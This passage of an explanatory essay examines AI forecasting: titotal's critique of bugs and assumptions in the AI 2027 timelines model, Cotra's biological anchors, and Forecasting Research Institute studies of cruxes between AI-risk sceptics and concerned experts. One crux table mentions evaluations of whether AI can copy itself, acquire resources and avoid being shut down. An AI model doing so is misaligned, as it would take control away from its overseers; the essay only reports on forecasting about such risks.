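Starting 60 times lower delays the superhuman coder by more than two years under exponential growth, but by less than four months under the 10% rule. Changing α, which nobody had measured, has a much larger effect than changing the measured starting point. An α of 5% gives 51 months, and an α of 15% gives 28.

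The length of the first doubling matters more than either, but readers could see how uncertain it was because Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months and explained where it came from. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, and the trend on SWE-bench Verified was faster still. For α they gave a single number, with reasons to expect some acceleration but none for 10% in particular.

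The rule also gives strange results at long horizons. An AI would go from tasks that take 1,000 work-years to ones that take 10,000 in about five weeks, even without help from AI researchers. It's hard to see what could cause this, since a company's chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

### What the critic found in the code

The forecasters had described the 10% rule in words and given almost no equations, so the critic, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, worked out the curve himself in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The formula breaks down once it has passed infinity, so for 2030 it gives a time horizon of about −2,542 − 11,372i, a complex number with no meaning as a length of time. He also described an experiment by a Reddit user who set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The full model still put the most likely date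 for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

A formula that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepted, but he wanted evidence for this one and thought the forecasters' reasons were weak. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after the main part of its training, and Grok 3 came out after one month. If so, the true gap between the two models was six months longer than their release dates suggest, and real progress was slower than it looked, which weakened the forecasters' case. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

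The forecasters also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan and carry out a long project needs few new skills for a longer one. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. Neither side had measured how hard each doubling of task length is.

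He then ran the model back to 2022 to see whether it matched the past. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The backward run implied that AI progress had become about two-thirds faster since 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI assistants had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster.

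The mismatch came from a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by equal ratios from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, it should have been the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead used the whole multiplier, taking the square root of 1.1 × 8.5 to get 3.06, so AI sped up research far too much in the model's middle years. Correcting this alone moved the median date about nine months later. Many readers could have missed the error, because the write-up described the method loosely and the bug was in one line of code.

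The code also revealed a problem in the more complicated version of the model, which Lifland preferred. That version begins with the date when AIs reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly what the best human could get, and then adds time for further obstacles such as large codebases and vague instructions. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put that date in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation code didn't include the curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

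At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these dates out of the write-up, but he withdrew the charge because a table listed them. He still objected that the text made the curve look like the source of the result. A reader who checked the curve would have learned almost nothing about the forecast. So publishing assumptions helps only if readers can tell which ones produced the result.

### The graph that was not a forecast

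Far more people saw a graph of the accelerating trend than read the model. The graph appeared on the *AI 2027* website, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with new results added. Alexander called the curve *AI 2027*'s prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that it was too early to call, but that a new result seemed consistent with the curve.

titotal found that no version of the timelines model had produced this curve. Its caption gave α as 15%, while the model used 10%. The website's version plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons made the fit look worse. The team told him that those two horizons were too short to be meaningful. He pointed out that the graph did include GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds, when GPT-3's figure was 2 seconds.

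In December 2025, the AI Futures Project explained in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the curve didn't match its caption either, because the code had applied the 15% cut to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. That logarithm doubles only a few times while the horizon grows from seconds to years, so the curve bent upwards much less than the caption suggested. The curve still reached a superhuman coder at about the date in the story because it rose faster in 2025.

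The team apologised for the bug but argued that it had understated their case. Because the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, new results would have looked better against the real forecast. That may be right, but in arguing it the team conceded titotal's main point, that people were comparing new results with a line nobody had forecast. The team also accepted that those results were mostly evidence that the doublings were fast, and gave little evidence of whether they were getting faster.

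### Six curves through the same points

METR's record had only 11 data points when titotal wrote, so many curves could fit it closely. He fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each, one of the type the forecasters used, with α at 8.4%, and a gentler one of his own. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first had reached infinity while the second gave a horizon of a few months.

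He then drew six curves, each with a story that could justify it, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential branch, with Jurkovic's central values and AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
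| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress accelerates gently (titotal's own curve) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. Some fit only if the reader accepts an argument for ignoring the earliest AIs, and the 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary. His point was that the choice of story, which the data cannot settle, determines whether the answer is one year, ten years or never.

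The two fastest curves have almost certainly failed, because METR's May 2026 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes is far short of even Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours. The same result does little to settle whether doublings are getting shorter. Fourteen months after March 2025, the formula with α at 10% gives a horizon of 2.9 hours, and equal doublings of 4.5 months give 2.2 hours. The measured figure is closer to the first, but equal doublings of just under four months would match it exactly. By March 2027, the formula gives about 38 hours, and equal doublings of 4.5 months give about 10. A forecaster who writes down the formula can therefore say in advance that the results of 2027 will be much better evidence than those of 2026.

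### What the authors changed and what they defended

The AI Futures Project had offered rewards for finding mistakes, and it paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another outside reader. Johnson's suggestions had already led Lifland to revise the model in May, before titotal published. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists how far each revision moved the median date in the simpler model. The largest change, an added 13 months, came from better accounting for diminishing returns, meaning that discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

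Lifland also replaced the fixed value of α with a range centred near 10%. This moved the median by only one month, because the lower values delay the superhuman coder, the higher values bring it forward, and the two effects roughly cancel at the median. The choice of α still matters, since the median would have moved much more if he had centred the range on 5%.

According to the *Response*, all the corrections prompted by the two critics, plus a few small ones from the team itself, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team considered this a normal amount of error for a young field and kept its main conclusion, that such an AI could plausibly arrive by 2027. A 30% chance supports that conclusion, but a reader who had planned around 55% would have reason to change those plans.

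The team kept the accelerating curve, and Lifland wrote that he should have given it more than a 45% chance. His main argument starts from METR's definition of a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a human. An AI that could do every task a human can, however long the human needs, would have an infinite horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. In April the forecasters had raised this argument without endorsing it, and titotal had rejected it, partly because he found the idea of an infinitely long task absurd.

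One objection is that even a very capable AI might fail more often as tasks get longer, which would make its horizon at 80% success finite. Lifland answered with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. Suppose an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of completing some very long task. A sped-up coder has time for 100 attempts and, if the attempts are independent, an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The coder must also recognise success, which is harder in research than in a task with a built-in test.

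If the argument is sound, growth must accelerate eventually, but the acceleration need not begin at 15 minutes and α need not be 10%. Lifland's experience of coding suggested that substantial acceleration would start somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, so he concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. He tried other formulas but found none that was both as simple and a better fit to his intuitions, so he kept the original for the next model, with α at about 8%. With that α, the hand calculation above gives 42 months instead of 37.

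Support for acceleration has since come from outside the team, though for a narrower set of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that, for software tasks whose results are easy to check, each doubling has already become easier than the last, at least at 50% success. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. But Redwood adds that on many other tasks AIs still make poor judgements and have trouble recognising them, and a superhuman coder would have to handle some of those tasks too.

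The team had a better answer to the complaint about the starting point. The *Response* argues that if doublings get faster as AI improves, a less capable AI should have slower doublings. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling too, which moves the whole curve to the right. On the same curve, the AI that starts at 15 seconds takes about 8.4 months for its first doubling and about 39 months to reach 15 minutes. Under this reading, starting 60 times lower adds more than three years, which is far more sensible than four months.

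So the 15-nanosecond experiment shows less than it appears to, because it combined a tiny horizon with a doubling time that METR had measured in much more capable AIs. But the published code treated the two inputs as separate, and nothing warned users that if they changed one, they should change the other.

### What readers gained

Publishing the code let critics with a general suspicion identify specific errors, which the authors could then correct. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, described this as posting a wrong answer at length, listening to the replies and making the model less wrong. Other forecasts have drawn specific criticism in the same way. In the *Response*, Kokotajlo recalls reading a published analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, whose median estimate for the cost of running a transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above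 GPT-4's. Because Sanders had written the number down, Kokotajlo could say that he thought it was far too high. If Sanders had given only a probability, Kokotajlo would have known that they disagreed but not why.

However, someone has to check the assumptions, and few people can or will. titotal wrote his critique in his spare time, and it was almost as long as the write-up it criticised. *The practical value of flawed models* had also examined the code, distrusted the superexponential branch and set its probability to about zero, but had missed how oddly the curve behaved and several other problems that titotal found. Even someone who reads the code may notice that an assumption looks wrong without seeing how it affects the forecast.

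The scenario also spread much faster than the corrections. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited its website within a few weeks of publication. Hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario beforehand, but these errors remained. Johnson's corrections came about a month after publication and titotal's after two. The team's full reply came in December. By then a YouTube video about the scenario had been watched millions of times, and most of its viewers probably didn't know about α.

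The team replied that *AI 2027* had gone viral but its timelines model had not. titotal suspected that people took the scenario seriously partly because it came with graphs, appendices and code, which a casual reader could mistake for solid evidence. The team's distinction is fair, but if titotal is right, the model still made the scenario more credible to people who never examined it. Neither side had data on why readers believed the scenario. In December the forecasters added a note to the model's page saying that the model relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

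More detail can also make checking harder. By titotal's count, the simpler model had nine parameters and the preferred one about five more. He thought a complicated model with so little data was likely to be worse than a plain trend line. Lifland answered that he would otherwise have adjusted for the same factors in his head, where nobody could examine them. The bug in the research multiplier gives some support to both views, because the extra part of the model made the bug possible, but critics could find it only because that part was written down. Readers needed to see that part because, without the help from AI research, Lifland's median in the preferred model was about four years later.

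A reader who rejects the assumptions learns little from the published date. If they think doublings won't speed up, a 2027 median that depends partly on accelerating doublings only shows them what the forecasters believed. But they can still put their own values into the formula. One user switched off the acceleration in the team's later model and got a date of 2042 for full automation of coding. Sceptics can use this result to see how much of their disagreement comes from that one assumption.

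However, changing the inputs can't test an assumption that the whole calculation depends on. Every version of the simple model assumes that an AI with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks could do the work of a company's engineers. METR's tasks are mostly well specified and easy to score, while much of an engineer's job is working out what to build. The forecasters knew this, and Lifland set his threshold at 10 years partly to allow for it. As titotal noted, the measure might still miss something essential. An AI could then reach any horizon without becoming a superhuman coder, a possibility that no value of α represents.

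### Biological anchors, five years on

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", is an older example of a forecast with stated assumptions, so later forecasters have had time to learn from it. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how she reached a date for "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that did as much, using the methods of the day. She reduced this enormous number each year to allow for better algorithms and looked for the year in which somebody could pay for the computation that was still needed. The "anchors" were biological quantities that she used to guess the training requirement, such as the computation a brain does during a person's life or the amount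 involved in all of evolution.

Cotra's central estimate fell in the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that her premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was twenty years too late. He mainly blames her figure for algorithmic progress, and a simple example shows how that figure could make such a large difference. Suppose that the required computation was ten billion times what companies could afford in 2020, and that the affordable amount doubled every year. The gap would close in about 24 years if algorithms improved by Cotra's 30% a year, and in about 13 if they improved by Alexander's 200%.

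*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. In the example, a requirement of only about 200,000 times the 2020 budget would also close the gap in 13 years, even with algorithms improving at 30% a year. A forecast date that is too late could therefore result from either error or both. Alexander could identify one mistake because researchers can measure how fast algorithms improve, but nobody can measure the computation that AGI requires until someone builds it.

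Events have not yet proved Cotra's date wrong. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer plausible and puts current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The "twenty years" therefore compares her date with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. The evidence against her figure for algorithms is much stronger than the evidence against her date.

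Stating the assumptions helped later researchers. Davidson's model, which belongs to the same family, inspired many choices in the *AI 2027* model, and the *Response* says that correcting some of its key inputs brings its median forward from about 2040 to about 2030. Davidson's successors could replace those numbers and keep the rest of his structure. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* also traces the idea of a horizon to Cotra's report. She used it to mean how much data a model must process during training before it is clear whether a change has helped. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of tasks that a finished AI can do, but both express the idea that long tasks are harder for AI than short ones.

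Correcting the algorithm figure in 2020 might not have produced a much earlier forecast. Forecasters often recheck their inputs when a date feels wrong, and Cotra might have raised the training requirement if her answer had come out at 2033. There is no evidence that she would have, but a list of assumptions can't rule it out because it records only the final values, not the ones the forecaster tried first.

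Cotra's report gave later forecasters assumptions to correct, which an answer of "I don't know" would not have done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought that her premises were plainly false and that "I don't know" would have been the better answer. The later forecasters kept the parts of her method that they could compare with data and replaced her anchors with their own judgements of what an AI would need. Those judgements still differ greatly. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was 80 times Jurkovic's in a model they published together.

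## Does recording disagreement locate it or reduce it?

Lifland and Jurkovic could trace much of their disagreement to one number, the length of task that a superhuman coder must handle. Most disputes about AI are harder to trace to a source. Two people may disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and nobody can settle that for decades. They can instead look for a crux that will be resolved within a few years and work out how much each possible answer would change their views.

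### How to measure a crux

Suppose A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and B puts it at 1%. They consider whether an event C will happen by 2030.

| | Chance of C | Risk today | Risk if C happens | Risk if C doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Gap in points | | 19 | 23 | 14 |

The last column follows from the others, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of their two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For B, that gives (1% − 0.1 × 2%) / 0.9, or about 0.9%. If C happens, both estimates rise, but A's rises by more points than B's, and the gap grows to 23 points. So an answer can widen a disagreement even when both people revise their estimates in the same direction.

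Whether C is likely to bring them closer depends on how likely C is, and they disagree about that too. The gap would average about 15 points with B's 10% and 18.6 with A's 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute combines the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, a 25% chance. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 23 + 0.75 × 14.1 = 16.3 points, which is 14% smaller than today's.

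The gap shrinks in expectation only because A and B disagree about how likely C is. If they gave C the same probability, and A stayed more worried either way, the expected gap would be exactly 19 points whatever their other numbers were. So people who agree on the chances of near-term events can't expect those events to narrow the gap between them.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an almost perfect crux. One person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the explosion will happen, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Finding out would close more than 99% of the gap between them.

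Percentage points are a poor measure of the distance between a small risk and a large one, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%. Rosenberg and his colleagues' measure instead asks how much each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates p and q, the two gains add up to:

(p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

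For A and B, this comes to 0.61 today, 0.64 if C happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, so C would close about 22% of the gap. The share is larger than 14% because A's estimate is 20 times B's today, but would be only 12.5 times B's if C happened and about 17 times if it didn't.

They also measure how much one person can expect to learn from a crux, compared with asking an oracle who knows whether the catastrophe will happen. A can expect to learn about 1.6% as much from C as from the oracle, and B about 0.8%. A's figure is small because A would still be very uncertain after hearing the answer to C, even though it would move A by five points either way.

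### A long argument between two camps

The institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments as well as for accurate forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

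The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs and all know one another's conclusions. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people may not start from the same beliefs and may find it hard to make their honest estimates known to everyone.

Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. Alexander suspected that many participants, possibly including the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk before. One participant reported noticing nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said that discussion had faded over the months. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time should have agreed more.

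The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited a "concerned" group of eleven people whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of this group, and the institute found others among AI safety and general researchers. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

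The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might transform this century, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

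| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The debate probably caused little of the fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the discussions. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

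A shortage of time or information no longer explained the disagreement well. In a survey at the end, each camp described the other's best arguments much as the other camp had. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The concerned group's list included the argument that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics omitted it when listing the concerned group's arguments, although their own list included the reverse argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The report quotes only one participant making the argument about survival, so the omission may mean little, but it fits Rosenberg and colleagues' account of where the camps started. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. If the two camps start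 from different beliefs, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them.

The result is better evidence about committed people than about someone who has not made up their mind. The institute chose both camps for their strong views, and the sceptics had already heard four months of argument in the tournament without being persuaded. But the sceptics weren't unusual among superforecasters, since more than half of that group would have met the 1% limit.

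### What the best cruxes could settle

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes. It also asked participants to spend an hour on each of four, including a fuller version of the most promising one. The table gives some of the best and worst. "Alignment" means getting an AI's goals to match what people intend.

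| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% |
| An AI-controlled robot can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% / 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.8% |
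| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| The computation needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% |
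| Three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −10.3% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row come from different people and need not be consistent with each other. The last column gives the median over all 121 pairings of a concerned participant with a sceptic. A negative share means the gap is expected to grow.

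For the METR question, the median pair were two participants the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would move only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Their combined chance of a positive finding was 22%, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points. On the logarithmic measure, the question would close 5.35% of the gap.

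That was the best result for a median pair, and it is only a quarter of what the invented event C would achieve. Most of the expected agreement also comes from the case where no evaluator has found these abilities by 2030, which would make the concerned group somewhat less worried. If an evaluator does find them, both camps will probably be more worried and further apart in percentage points.

The sceptics' confidence, whether or not it was justified, limited how much they could expect any crux to change their estimates. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The median sceptic said that a METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

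The two groups' most informative questions were both about people they already trusted. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said that such a change would not alter their own views at all. Rosenberg and his colleagues think the most likely reason for trusting peers is that careful people who change their minds must have seen surprising evidence. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to measure, because neither question specifies what the evidence would be.

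Some popular subjects of debate made no difference to the median person in either camp. These included American economic growth, a law requiring companies to test AI before deploying it, and whether Democrats and Republicans would come to differ sharply over AI. This may be partly because of how the questions were worded. Several participants noted that American growth had reached 4% in the late 1990s, so they would not have learned much about AI from another such period.

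An economic explosion, defined in the report as world output growing by more than 15% in one year before 2070, would be much harder to ignore. The concerned group's median chance of it was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every estimate in the concerned group was higher than every sceptic's. But when the institute asked what such growth would mean for the risk, ten participants said that the risk would be higher, eight that it would be lower, and four that it would not change. Some took the growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Both camps were divided on this. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI-risk debates, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Growth figures could settle the factual dispute about whether an explosion happens, but not the causal dispute about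 how it would affect the risk.

Conditional forecasts can also be misread. A strict AI law might make AI safer, but governments might pass one only after something alarming happens. So a participant who gives a higher risk "if the law passes" may still think the law is good.

The camps could agree more by 2030 than the 5% figure suggests, because the institute asked about one event at a time and nobody knows how participants would react to several surprises together. The shares can't simply be added, because an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to do other things on the list. Some pairs had much better cruxes than the median pair. The METR question would close 23% of the gap between a sceptic at 1.1% and a concerned participant at 30%. But with only eleven people in each camp, the ranking of most questions could easily be due to chance.

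### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps agreed much more about whether AI would eventually do great harm. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
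| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians too, so the columns don't add up. Both camps also expected "powerful AI", able to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics saying never.

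In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained why powerful AI might take centuries to reach that position. The last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones and still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. An AI would need robots to control physical resources, and robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might also decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

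The closeness of 40% and 30% doesn't mean much, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, and even a small yearly risk adds up to a large total over that long. The breakdown by date is more useful. It shows that many of the sceptics also saw a danger from AI, but thought it was further away and would leave people more time to respond. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

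### What the authors of AI 2027 and their critics both expect

The sceptics in that project were mostly generalists. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, are computer scientists who had already argued in public with the *AI 2027* team. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, whose own survey had found his readers' forecasts overconfident, then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen signed it, as did Narayanan and Kapoor.

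Much of the agreement depends on the essay's definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. All the authors accept that before strong AGI, AI will behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one part of a job, another part will hold up the work, and businesses will adopt AI gradually. They also accept that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which laboratories can't speed up much.

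The authors also agreed on several forecasts. They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought AI might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they expected that early that year most people would still have jobs and AI would not yet be discovering new science independently.

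Only two of the five people whose views the essay compares, Larsen and Kapoor, attended the workshop, so it was a limited search. Loose wording also made it easier for the authors to agree. Anyone can accept that saturated benchmarks are "possible" and that an unreliable travel assistant would not be a great surprise, because neither statement would be wrong whatever happened.

The forecast that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029 allows for particularly large disagreement. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Suppose that one author gave it a 40% chance by the end of 2028 and another gave it 2%. Both could sign the forecast, though they would disagree more about this event than the institute's two camps did about METR's findings. The authors also agree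 on what its arrival would mean, so the question is close to the perfect crux that Rosenberg and his colleagues described. Unfortunately, only the arrival of strong AGI, the event people want warning of, could settle it in Kokotajlo's favour.

Their remaining near-term dispute is about how well benchmark scores measure an AI's usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, because an AI may fix the software faults in SWE-bench better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that scores overstate usefulness but think the gap is smaller. They regard RE-Bench and METR's set of software tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both sides already expect scores to rise, so higher scores cannot settle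 this dispute.

The authors ended by saying they were working together on metrics that would distinguish their two futures in advance. The arithmetic of cruxes suggests that such a metric needs a result to which the two sides give different probabilities beforehand. Reliability at everyday tasks would eventually qualify, because the *AI 2027* team thought the flaws would plausibly be fixed within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected that to take much longer. But a result in the early 2030s would come too late if Kokotajlo's median is right. One reader of the essay proposed a test that could be run sooner, of whether an AI could learn to make complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If it could, the need for long experience in the real world would seem less of a limit on the speed of progress.

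Narayanan and Kapoor have named another possible crux, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a passage the essay quotes, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. They still doubt it would lead to superintelligence, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. To use it as a crux, the two sides would have to agree on how much of the research an AI must do, and with how little human help, to count as recursive self-improvement.

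### The shared predictions in 2026

The forecast about benchmarks was on track less than a year after publication. It listed ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out, as a test that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%, while humans could solve every puzzle. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for running a model through the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory.

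Whether AI has nearly saturated the test therefore depends on which score a reader accepts. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. It also says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a high score on an "AGI" benchmark doesn't show that AGI has arrived. But the *AI 2027* team agreed that benchmarks and real work differ, so this helps neither side much. SWE-bench Verified has a different problem. OpenAI found that it rejects some correct answers, so nobody can tell from the score whether an AI has mastered the task.

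The prediction that AI will not be discovering new science early in 2029 is more doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Even a proof that passes the check may prove something slightly different from what the manuscript claims, or something of no interest. Mathematicians will need time to judge which results are correct, new and valuable.

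If a fair number pass, both sides will have been wrong about the same thing, and more than two years early. They could still argue over what "independently" means, since the essay didn't define it, or say that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check it, but the sentence would still be wrong as most readers would have understood it.

These rivals' agreement is weaker support for a claim than five separate forecasts would have been, because they had read much of the same evidence and had edited one text until it satisfied them all. The 2022 tournament had a clearer case of a shared mistake. The median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but it got there in 2025. The rivals' agreement does show that their larger dispute doesn't depend on the point they agree on. It also suggests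 that the next few years may do little to settle that dispute.

### Is a map of the dispute worth having?

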